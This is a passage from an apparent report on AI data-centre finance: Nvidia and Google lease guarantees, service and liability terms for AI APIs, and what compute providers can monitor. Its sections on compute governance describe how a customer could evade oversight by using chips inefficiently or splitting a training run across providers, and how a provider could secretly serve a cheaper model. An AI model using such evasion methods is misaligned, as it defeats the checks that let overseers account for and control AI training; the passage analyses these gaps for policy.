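Nvidia made a much larger promise in August 2026, when it guaranteed part of what OpenAI will owe for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SoftBank's SB Energy will build and own the campus, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. The guarantees cover nine buildings with about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia will pay at most $105 billion in total, compared with the $250 billion that news reports had suggested in July. It can choose to support about 3.8 gigawatts more.

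These are residual value guarantees, like Meta's, but Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, whereas Meta may have to pay if it decides not to renew. If OpenAI ends a lease in a way the lease allows, Nvidia's guarantee for that building also ends, so SB Energy could lose its tenant and its guarantor at the same time.

#### What has to happen before Nvidia pays

Nvidia has filed a partly redacted form of the contract, which sets out the main steps:

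1. SB Energy finishes a building, and OpenAI's lease begins. Nvidia expects the first building in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts at the end of January 2028.
2. OpenAI's tenant company becomes insolvent, or fails to pay and the landlord has the right to end the lease and intends to do so.
3. Nvidia checks the claim and pays certain costs in the meantime.
4. Nvidia chooses what to do. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so, have the landlord look for a new tenant or a buyer, or let the lease end. It can also postpone the choice for up to a year if it keeps paying certain costs.
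5. If Nvidia hasn't taken over the lease, it pays any remaining shortfall, up to the cap.

Money the landlord recovers from a new lease or a sale reduces the shortfall, according to Nvidia's August announcement to investors, quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). The exact formula is among the redacted terms.

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says that its support includes defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as a commitment on residual value. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, is therefore only partly right to describe the guarantee as covering the value of the buildings and not what OpenAI owes. The filed contract lets Nvidia choose whether SB Energy must look for a new tenant or a buyer, although the detailed conditions for each option are redacted.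 Dina says instead that SB Energy must look for a tenant first and a buyer only if that fails.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The amount Nvidia guarantees is based on the costs of the buildings, power and transmission, so anyone who finances the chips will need other protection. The guarantee does not cover the full cost of the site or everything OpenAI owes. Nvidia owes no shortfall payment on an unfinished building, so SB Energy and its lenders bear most of the construction risk. The contract defines a termination payment for the period before a building is finished, but the payment's terms are redacted.

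Each guarantee lasts at most 20 years and ends sooner if OpenAI reaches a satisfactory credit rating or provides suitable security from a bank or insurer. This makes sense for lenders, who no longer need Nvidia's guarantee once OpenAI's own credit is good enough. They still take the risk that OpenAI gets into financial trouble years after a good rating has ended the guarantee.

OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays. But Nvidia would need this money only after OpenAI had missed its rent or become insolvent, when OpenAI would be least able to repay it. Nvidia warns that it might not recover the money promptly or in full.

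#### Who can claim after a sale

SB Energy can sell a building and its lease but keep the right to Nvidia's payments if it first notifies Nvidia and obtains a written waiver from the buyer. The signed guarantee for the first building, which SB Energy filed on 19 November, contains the same clause (Perera, 2026, *Who Pays First*).

Suppose an investor buys a building for $12 billion and SB Energy keeps the claim on Nvidia's guarantee. OpenAI later defaults, the building is then worth $7 billion, and Nvidia owes $5 billion. Nvidia pays that $5 billion to SB Energy, which has already been paid for the building, and the buyer bears the loss. A well-advised buyer would therefore pay much less than $12 billion. The buyer's lender also needs to read the waiver, because it could otherwise assume that the guarantee came with the building. There is no report that SB Energy has sold any of the buildings.

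#### What Nvidia gets

In return, the campus must use Nvidia's computing systems for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. That commitment is probably worth far more to Nvidia than a guarantee fee. Nvidia estimates that each generation of chips installed there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At the 71% to 72% gross margin it expects for its next quarter, even the lower figure would yield about $107 billion in gross profit, slightly more than the cap on the guarantees. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell many of them elsewhere, so not all of this profit depends on the guarantees.

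Nvidia (2026) also announced a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy. The investment gives Nvidia a financial interest in the landlord as well as in the chip sales.

The contract gives Nvidia a step-in right, which means that if OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia could replace it as tenant or choose another company to do so. Nvidia would then decide who gets a very large amount of computing capacity, since the nine buildings average about 470 megawatts each. Nvidia would not automatically get the chips already inside, which might belong to OpenAI or its lenders.

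Nvidia's influence is narrower before a default. SB Energy and OpenAI can't change the lease or the main power contracts without Nvidia's consent, and Nvidia can cover a missed payment itself to keep a lease in force. Its employees may enter the site to inspect or remove Nvidia's equipment. The published terms don't let Nvidia monitor OpenAI's training runs or forbid particular uses of the computers. As the only permitted supplier, Nvidia could still pressure OpenAI by delaying new chips, though this would hurt its own sales somewhat.

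### Google's guarantees of data centre leases

Google has backed leases for Fluidstack, the company that supplies and runs data centre sites for Anthropic. The landlords started out as bitcoin miners and have land and power but weak credit. In December 2025 one of them, Hut 8, announced a 15-year lease with Fluidstack for 245 megawatts at a Louisiana campus intended for Anthropic. The lease is worth about $7 billion, and Google promised to cover the payments for the full 15 years if Fluidstack doesn't make them.

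Google had given smaller guarantees earlier that year, covering up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations at a TeraWulf site in New York and $1.4 billion at a Cipher Mining site in Texas. In return it received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for about 14% of TeraWulf and 5% of Cipher. Neither landlord named Anthropic as the final user, although Anthropic announced that November that it would build data centres with Fluidstack in both states.

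These guarantees add to Google's exposure to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack might be unable to pay its landlords, and Google would then have to pay them. Google would probably also lose money on its Anthropic shares and on its own contract to supply Anthropic with compute.

Besides the warrants, Google benefits because the guarantees help create data centre space outside its own sites for a customer that uses its TPU chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that sales of TPU systems contributed to 103% growth in its cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

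The landlords' announcements don't mention a right for Google to take over the capacity after a default. The full contracts may well include one, since a company that might have to pay 15 years of rent would want the right to use or sublet the building.

With such a right, Google could take over the lease if Fluidstack failed, even if Anthropic, a competitor, was using the building and paying on time. Anthropic could protect itself with a non-disturbance clause, which would require whoever took over the lease to let it stay on the same terms. Without one, Google might be able to raise the price or take the space for its own models, though its stake in Anthropic gives it some reason not to.

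Guaranteeing the rent doesn't by itself let Google see or restrict what Anthropic runs in these buildings. Owning shares in a landlord doesn't either, because a landlord normally has no access to a tenant's software.

### Circular finance and concentrated losses

Critics describe many of these deals as circular finance. A chipmaker helps a customer raise money, the customer buys its chips, and the sales make the chipmaker look stronger and better able to help the next customer. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, call the Ohio deal the latest example of Nvidia financing the infrastructure around its chips. When the possible $250 billion guarantee became public in July, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day, according to Fortune (2026).

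The criticism applies more strongly to Nvidia's cash investments than to its guarantees. If Nvidia invests in a company that spends the cash on Nvidia's chips, some of Nvidia's revenue is its own money coming back. Under a guarantee, Nvidia pays only if the company it backs fails to meet its obligations, and by 17 November it had paid nothing under any of its guarantees. But a guarantee still leads to sales that might not have happened without Nvidia's credit, so those sales are weaker evidence of demand than purchases by a company that could borrow on its own.

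Nvidia denies that the Ohio deal is circular because OpenAI will pay the rent. It also says other companies could use the capacity if OpenAI didn't, and current rents support this. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that customers renewing long rentals of older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Rents for the newer B300 chips had risen more than 60% since their introduction.

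High rents show that AI companies want chips, but some pay with investors' money. The debt is safer if households and businesses outside the industry pay enough for AI to cover the rent. Anthropic's fast-growing revenue suggests that many do. However, Kress also said that the price of tokens, the units in which companies sell AI output, had fallen nearly 60% since May. At the lower price, customers must use about two and a half times as much AI to keep revenue level. Demand in 2026 is also weak evidence of whether OpenAI can pay its Ohio rent in the 2040s.

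Even if demand is real, Nvidia has many promises and investments that would lose value in the same slump:

| Nvidia's exposure | Amount | Date | When Nvidia could lose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply commitments | About $390 billion | November 2026 | Demand for chips falls |
| Guarantees for data centre projects | Up to $118 billion | October 2026 | Tenants default and the sites are worth too little to others |
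| Equity investments | $99 billion | July 2026 | The companies lose value |
| Money owed by customers | $81 billion | October 2026 | Customers don't pay |
| Capacity promised to neoclouds | $36 billion | July 2026 | Neoclouds can't find enough customers |
| Leases Nvidia plans to pass on | $20 billion | July 2026 | Nobody takes them over |

The largest figure is for parts and manufacturing, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026), so most of Nvidia's bet on future demand is not in guarantees. The guarantees make the bet riskier because Nvidia would have to pay them when its chip sales were probably falling too. As Universal Asset Owners point out, Nvidia's revenue depends partly on the tenant it guarantees, and the value of the site depends on demand for Nvidia's products.

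Nvidia could probably afford a bad outcome in Ohio alone. Its profit was $59.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so the full $105 billion would be less than two quarters' profit at that rate. It would owe that much only if OpenAI defaulted on every building and the sites were worth almost nothing to anyone else. A general collapse in demand would be much harder to absorb, because profits would fall while several of the losses in the table came at once.

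If a bank has lent to five neoclouds and all five loans depend on Nvidia's backstop, doubts about Nvidia would weaken them all at once, so the bank's risk is less spread out than it may appear. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) mentions fears of a bubble that could threaten the wider financial system. Lenders can reduce their risk by checking whether each neocloud could repay its loan without Nvidia. Nishball and colleagues say the best lenders now closely examine each neocloud's customers, prices and operations.

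By November Nvidia was becoming more selective. Kress told analysts that it would choose carefully which companies to help and would give priority to land, power and building shells. These last longer than chips, so Nvidia has a better chance of recovering its money from them after a default. Small neoclouds that need help paying for chips may find it harder to get Nvidia's support.

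## Outages, faults and legal claims

The guarantees from Nvidia and Google protect landlords and lenders if a tenant stops paying, but they don't cover a bank whose customer service software fails because the AI model behind it is down. The bank has to rely on its own service contract, and the standard terms leave it with most of the loss.

### Uptime promises

Uptime is the share of time that a service works. Over a 30-day month, a promise of 99.9% uptime allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, while 99.5% allows 3.6 hours.

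The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) commits AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep Bedrock available 99.9% of each month. For each five-minute interval, AWS calculates the share of the customer's requests that did not return a server error, then averages these shares over the month. An interval with no requests counts as fully available, so a customer that notices an outage and stops sending requests raises the measured availability. Ten minutes of failure at the busiest time of day count the same as ten minutes at night, and a slow or wrong answer counts as a success.

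AI labs often promise less. Anthropic's default service offers only "best-effort availability", and *Service tiers* lists a tier targeting 99.5% uptime that the company no longer sells. OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime to customers who pay extra for faster responses, but its *Fast mode for API Customers* lists guaranteed speeds only for several older models, not for GPT-6 models.

### What a service credit is worth

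If Bedrock's uptime falls below 99.9%, Amazon credits the customer 10% of that month's Bedrock charges in the affected region. The credit rises to 25% if uptime is below 99% and to 100% if it is below 95%.

Suppose a software company pays $100,000 a month for model responses and loses $5,000 of sales for every hour its product is down. The table shows how much the company would get back after one complete outage in a 30-day month.

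| Length of outage | Uptime | Credit | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 99.91% | $0 | $3,333 |
| 2 hours | 99.72% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 8 hours | 98.89% | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| 20.5 hours | 97.15% | $25,000 | $102,500 |
| 37 hours | 94.86% | $100,000 | $185,000 |

The 20.5-hour row matches a real record, though the real downtime may have been split across several outages. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. If the downtime had been spread evenly over three months, Amazon's schedule would give the customer 10% each month, or $30,000 in total. The customer would recover less than a third of its loss whether the downtime was spread out this way or came all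 at once.

A customer on Anthropic's standard terms would have no right to even that much. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides its services "as is" and "as available" and doesn't promise they will be uninterrupted.

To collect a credit from Amazon, the customer must open a support case within about two months, list each affected interval and supply its own logs. The credit only reduces future bills, and it is normally the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy". It stays at 25% between 7.2 and 36 hours of downtime, so within that range Amazon's only incentives to restore service sooner are lost sales and angry customers.

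### When the provider owes nothing

A force majeure clause excuses a party that fails to perform because of events outside its control, such as a flood or a war. Amazon's uptime promise excludes such events and any suspension its agreement allows. It also excludes failures caused by "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". Read broadly, that exclusion would cover one of the main faults a customer might worry about.

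A force majeure clause matters even more when the customer owes a minimum payment. Suppose the customer must pay at least $10 million for a month, and a flood closes the data centre for half of that month. If the clause excuses only the provider, the customer still owes $10 million for half the compute. If it also reduces the minimum in proportion, the customer owes $5 million.

Anthropic can suspend its service if a vendor cuts off something the service depends on, or if Anthropic reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving the customer. It accepts "no liability" for the consequences. If a compute supplier withdrew its chips, Anthropic might be able to pass the shortage on to its customers without compensating them.

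In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, and restored them after the government lifted the restrictions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A customer that the restrictions didn't cover could argue that the law never prevented Anthropic from serving it. Even if that argument succeeded, the limits on what the customer could recover would still apply.

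### Liability caps

Anthropic's standard terms exclude claims for lost profits, lost revenue and the cost of buying a substitute. They cap other claims at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The software company in the example would recover none of its $102,500 loss, even though its cap would be $1.2 million, because the whole loss is lost sales. The cap matters more for direct costs, such as repairing a damaged system. A customer that signed up last month and has paid $100,000 can recover at most $100,000 of those costs.

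The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has the same 12-month cap but gives customers slightly more protection. OpenAI promises the service will broadly match its documentation, and the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If OpenAI breaks its security commitments, the customer can also claim indirect losses, though usually only up to the cap.

A liability cap is reasonable because a single fault can hit every customer at once, and the provider doesn't know how much each stands to lose. Customers that would lose a lot of money in an outage can also keep another company's model ready. The case for a cap is weaker for faults that customers can't see or prepare for.

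### Copyright claims over outputs

Providers are more generous about copyright. By January 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several others offered paying customers an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's legal losses), according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. If a copyright owner sues a customer over something the model wrote, the provider defends the case and pays any damages. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI applies its liability cap to this indemnity. Anthropic also covers claims about the data it used to train the model.

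Customers lose this cover under both OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and Anthropic's terms if they knew or should have known that the output infringed someone's rights, had no right to use the material they put in, or used the output in a way that violates a trademark. OpenAI also withdraws cover if customers ignored its filters or citation features, and offers none for beta services.

The exclusion for modified outputs could affect many ordinary users. Suppose a programmer asks a model for code, adds a few lines and puts the result into a larger product, but the model had copied 200 lines from a protected program. Anthropic excludes a claim only "to the extent" that it arises from the customer's changes or from combining the output with other technology, so it would probably still cover a claim about the copied lines. OpenAI's exclusion applies where the customer modified the output or combined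 it with other products, without that limit. Read literally, it could remove cover even though the programmer's changes had nothing to do with the claim.

Court rulings so far have dealt more with providers than with their customers. In June 2025 a US judge held that Anthropic's training on books it had lawfully bought was fair use, but that its use of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025). In November 2025 a Munich court ruled on outputs rather than training, holding OpenAI, and not its users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. Neither the Munich case nor the Anthropic case tested an indemnity.

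### When an AI agent makes a mistake

The indemnities cover intellectual property, not bad advice or mistaken purchases. OpenAI tells customers who use its agents: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Customers must also set limits for the agents and supervise them. If an agent orders 1,000 laptops instead of 100, the customer has to work out the bill with the seller.

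The customer chooses how much the agent can spend and whether a person must approve large orders, so bearing some of the risk encourages the customer to be careful. But only the provider can fix a fault that makes thousands of agents fail in the same way. Under the standard terms, the provider has little financial reason to do so, apart from the fear of losing customers.

Courts have also been reluctant to let companies blame their software. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal didn't decide whether a company in that position could recover the money from its software supplier.

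An injured person who never signed the contract isn't bound by its limits and may be able to sue the AI lab directly. But the lab may then pass the cost back to its customer. Under its services agreement, OpenAI can demand that a business cover claims related to any application it built with OpenAI's models, and no cap applies. Anthropic's equivalent is narrower, covering claims about data the customer supplied or about uses that broke Anthropic's rules.

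### Quality the customer can't see

A provider could also charge for an expensive model and secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. No uptime measure would detect this, because the cheaper model's answers still count as successes.

The usual ways of charging make the problem worse. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) points out that a flat subscription rewards a provider for cutting quality to save money, while a price per token rewards long-winded answers. As evidence, it cites complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Boris Cherny, who created the tool, attributed a decline on complex tasks to two design changes: the model now decided how long to think, and its default effort was set to medium. The decline is weak evidence of deliberate cheating, since the changes also made the tool faster, and customers who pay per token pay less when the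 model thinks less.

OpenAI promises to notify its business customers if an update makes the service materially worse, and they can then end the contract within five business days. This right is of little use against a secret change, because it depends on OpenAI sending the notice.

Customers can test the model themselves, but results vary by chance. If a model normally solves 61% of a customer's tasks, its score on a sample of 50 will often be seven points higher or lower. A drop to 50% might be due to the provider switching models or to chance.

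### Paying for observed results

Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, look for a payment rule that makes the provider want to use the better model even though the customer can't see which one it uses. They account for customers usually being able to leave at any time.

The numbers come from a public leaderboard that runs AI agents on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a solution works. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of the tasks at $27.03 each, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05 each. A provider that earns a flat fee saves $18.98 per task by secretly using Sonnet instead of Opus.

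Paying only for solved tasks doesn't necessarily encourage the provider to use Opus, the more expensive model. If the customer leaves after the first solved task, the provider gets one payment whichever model it uses, but reaching that point costs it $44 on average with Opus ($27.03/0.61) and $16 with Sonnet ($8.05/0.50). Paying only if every task is solved doesn't work either, because a customer that leaves after the first failure pays nothing, and the provider has no reason to spend more on Opus.

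The rule that works with the smallest maximum payment compares how well the results fit each model. Let p be the promised model's success rate and q the cheaper model's. After s solved and f failed tasks, calculate:

M = (q/p)^s × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^f

When the contract ends, the customer pays a fixed amount B if M is at most 1, and nothing otherwise. Here each solved task multiplies M by about 0.82 and each failure by about 1.28, so after 25 tasks the provider gets paid if it solved at least 14.

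If both sides knew the contract would last exactly 25 tasks, an honest provider would reach 14 about 77% of the time and a cheating one about 35%. Cheating would save the provider $474.50 but lower its chance of payment by 42 percentage points, so the payment, B, must be at least about $1,130 (474.50/0.42) to deter cheating. When the customer can leave early, B must be high enough to deter cheating under every exit rule the customer might use.

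In this example, an honest provider would go unpaid 23% of the time, which few companies would accept. The customer can instead agree to pay unless M exceeds 20, which limits that risk to 5% no matter when the contract ends. Velasevic and colleagues found that this protection requires a larger B, and that the extra cost grows as the maximum length of the contract rises from 25 to 200 tasks.

They also designed a contract to stop a provider from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 3.7, and found that it also deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard. This isn't guaranteed. In a made-up example, a similar contract sometimes failed to deter the use of a model that was both less accurate and more expensive than the one it was designed against.

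A customer that doesn't know the cheaper model's success rate can use a running score that rises when results fall below the advertised standard and drops when they exceed it. The customer can then judge the results without knowing that rate, but setting B still requires estimates of both models' costs and success rates.

The calibration uses public API prices, which may be far from a provider's cost of running each model, and it didn't involve a real provider deciding whether to cheat. The amount B also stays the same however many tasks the customer submits, so a customer who left after a single solved task would owe all of it. Velasevic and colleagues suggest that discounts and refunds could turn B into monthly or per-use payments.

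Many tasks have no tests like SWE-bench's, and checking a legal memo or a medical summary costs money. In an experiment that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe, the customer saved on checking by inspecting only short answers and paid 47 cents for each one that passed. Long answers, which were more likely to come from the best model, earned 3 cents without inspection. The customer came out 14% better off than under the best simpler scheme. Providers could learn such a rule and pad their answers, so the saving might not last.

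The model also assumes that the customer has enough bargaining power to set the payment terms. A government or a large bank might have that power, but a small company that accepts a provider's online terms does not. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only powerful customers will be able to negotiate payment by results.

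## What the owner of compute can see, forbid and stop

The company that owns the chips usually doesn't know what its customers are calculating, just as a customer often can't tell which model answered its request. The owner does know who pays the bill and how much electricity the machines draw, and it learns more if it runs more of the equipment and software itself.

### From an empty building to a hosted application

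A landlord that lets an empty building knows the tenant's name, collects the rent and reads the electricity meter. The tenant may not be the company that uses the computers. At Hut 8's campus, for example, the tenant is Fluidstack and the user is Anthropic. The meter readings hint at how the computers are used, because a load that stays near its maximum for weeks looks more like a training run than one that rises and falls with office hours. The landlord can cut the power or lock the doors, but it can't stop one job and leave the rest running.

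An owner of bare machines knows how many chips the customer has, how they are connected and how long the customer has had them. It also runs the network, so it can measure how much data moves between servers and to the outside world. But it doesn't normally know which program is running.

In a managed cluster, the provider also runs the software that assigns jobs to machines, so it can see when each job starts, how many chips the job uses and how heavily it uses them. The provider's staff may be technically able to access the customer's code and data, but contracts usually forbid this except for maintenance or under a legal order.

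A company that hosts an application has to process every request, so it can scan the content as it passes through. It can check again later only if it still has the prompts.

| What the company can observe | Empty building | Bare machines | Managed cluster | Hosted application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Tenant | Direct customer | Direct customer and its user accounts | Account holder |
| Payment | Rent | Rent or hourly charges | Rent or hourly charges | Charges for use |
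| Power draw | Whole site | Each server | Each server, matched to jobs | Each server, if it runs them |
| Chip hours | No | Hours rented | Hours rented and how hard the chips worked | Number and size of requests |
| Network traffic | Very little | Volume, timing and destination | The same, matched to jobs | Each request |
| Content | No | No | Usually off limits under the contract | Yes, during processing |

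Several of these companies can be involved in one request. If a lab serves its model from rented bare machines, the lab can read a hacker's prompts, while the owner of the machines sees only electricity use and network traffic. The lab is therefore much better placed to notice that its model is being misused, although the owner is better placed to notice that somebody is training a large new one.

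### Encryption and confidential computing

Customers can encrypt stored data with their own keys, so the provider knows its size and location but not its contents. They can also encrypt data as it moves across the network. But a chip normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it, and someone who controls the machine might be able to read it then.

Confidential computing greatly limits what the owner can see. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the owner's software can't read. It computes a hash of the code loaded there and signs it with a key that the chipmaker built in. The customer checks the signature and hash, and releases its decryption key only if the right code is running. Nvidia's H100 and some AMD and Intel processors have this feature.

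The owner can still see power draw, chip hours and traffic volumes. The same signature could also help with oversight, because a customer could use it to prove that it ran a particular safety test without revealing its model. But the proof covers only what happened inside the protected area, so it can't show that the customer did nothing dangerous on other machines.

### The proposal to make compute providers intermediaries

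*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a role for companies that supply very large amounts of compute similar to that of banks, which check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them. Compute providers would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer used, check customers' claims about their work, and restrict access for customers who broke the rules. They would watch only the few customers able to build the most advanced models, and could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

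#### Identity and quantity

Heim and colleagues thought identity checks were probably feasible for large customers. Providers already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, although a determined customer can fake many of these. For the biggest orders, Heim and colleagues suggested the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners.

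They also considered compute accounting, which estimates how much calculation a customer has done, to be feasible. The simplest version needs only billing data:

C = N × P × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak speed, u is the fraction of that speed the customer achieves, and t is the time in seconds. The US threshold for reporting a training run was then 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching it would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed.

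That number depends on the assumed peak speed. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, which brings the requirement down to about 38,000 chips. With 8-bit numbers, the chip is roughly twice as fast, and 19,000 might be enough. An owner of bare machines doesn't know which format its customer uses, so its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. An estimate that rough is accurate enough to identify the largest customers, but it is a poor basis for accusing one of narrowly crossing a threshold.

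#### What kind of work it is

The formula gives an upper limit on all the computing the customer did, but it doesn't show whether that was one huge training run, a hundred small ones, or a model answering the public's questions. To tell these apart, the provider needs workload classification, which infers the type of job from activity visible from the outside. In 2024 a large training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular bursts of traffic between them and little internet traffic.

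Heim and colleagues judged this likely to be feasible for large training runs and for large-scale use of finished models. In one earlier study, classifiers identified types of AI job with 95% accuracy. But the researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers are more varied.

Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs a year, of which 10 are undeclared training runs that the law requires customers to report. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would catch nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 50 other jobs, so five out of six warnings would be false. The proposal therefore combines classification with customers' own declarations and follow-up questions.

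#### Limits of the proposal

Providers couldn't check which data a customer trained on or which safety tests it ran without looking at confidential code and data. Heim and colleagues thought confidential computing might eventually solve this, but in 2024 the techniques weren't yet fully proven in commercial use. A provider could easily cut off an account, but not being able to see inside it made it hard to cut off just one dangerous model. Existing security was probably good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly too weak against government hackers.

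A customer can also disguise a training run, for instance by using the chips less efficiently. On a run costing tens of millions of dollars, the wasted money might deter most companies. A customer could also split the run among several providers. If any use above 10^26 operations must be reported, a lab planning a run ten times that size would need more than ten providers to go unreported, and Heim and colleagues doubted that it could find that many with enough chips.

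By 2026, using many providers was normal, as Anthropic's long list of suppliers shows. But its contracts would not hide much, because they are worth billions, while a run that just reaches the threshold costs about $200 million on H100s at $2.50 per chip-hour. The harder problem is that each provider sees only its own part of a customer's computing, so providers would have to share information about customers without breaking competition law.

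Some labs, such as Google and SpaceX, own their data centres, so they would be checking themselves. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

#### After 2024

Policy has mostly moved away from the idea. Heim and colleagues built their case study on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify certain customers and be able to shut down the machines those customers use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The narrower law he signed in 2025, SB 53, puts its safety duties on AI developers instead.

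Technical changes have also made classification harder. Labs now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of trial answers and learns from their scores. From outside, much of this looks like serving customers. Training across distant sites has also become easier. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on chips spread over three continents. The model was tiny by the leading labs' standards, so this weakens the assumption that a training run needs one big site but doesn't disprove it for the largest models. Identity checks and compute accounting have held up better than classification because they don't depend on how the customer trains.

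### Usage policies and suspension

Usage policies can be broad. Google Cloud's standard terms, for example, forbid uses that can cause death or serious harm. The suspension clause determines how quickly the provider can act on such a rule. It may require a proven breach or only a reasonable suspicion, allow suspension of one service or the whole account, and give the customer time to reply.

It also matters who pays during a suspension. A customer renting 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour pays $600,000 a day. If the rent continues, a mistaken suspension of one week costs the customer $4.2 million on top of the lost work. If the rent stops, the owner loses that money and so has a strong reason not to suspend the customer. A contract could deal with both problems by holding the rent in a separate account until someone decides whether the suspension was justified.

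In a general cloud with thousands of customers, the provider writes the policy and most customers accept it. Suspending a typical customer costs the provider very little, because it can disable one subscription, leave that customer's other subscriptions running and soon rent the machines to someone else.

A company that leases a whole cluster to one lab at least knows whose work every machine is doing. But the lab probably negotiated the policy, and the owner may have no practical way to stop one project without stopping them all. The owner's lenders may also depend on the lab's rent. SpaceX, for example, would lose a large part of its revenue by cutting off Anthropic's access, even if its contracts allow it.

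### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft sells cloud storage, AI services and other software to Israel's defence ministry under what it calls a standard commercial relationship. In May 2025, after employees and others protested, Microsoft (2025) announced the result of a review. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

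On 6 August, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system reportedly recorded millions of calls a day. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* summarises the Guardian's findings, including that the unit had a "customised and segregated area" of Azure. Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the military had used the calls to prepare air strikes.

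Microsoft said on 15 August that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

#### What Microsoft could check

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. Nobody had opened the ministry's files. The investigators had used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report. This evidence included information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

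Records like these can show what a customer bought, where and how much data it stored, and what it told Microsoft's engineers. At an ordinary audio quality of 128 kilobits a second, 11,500 terabytes would hold about 200 million hours of calls, but the same space could also hold satellite images or backups. The volume therefore fits the Guardian's account without proving it, and the emails may have mattered more than the usage figures. Microsoft had the formal authority to stop the service all along, but it did not know enough to use that authority until journalists reported what they had found. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

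Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) notes that the inquiry did not establish exactly what data the military stored or how it used them, because nobody examined the data.

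#### What the suspension achieved

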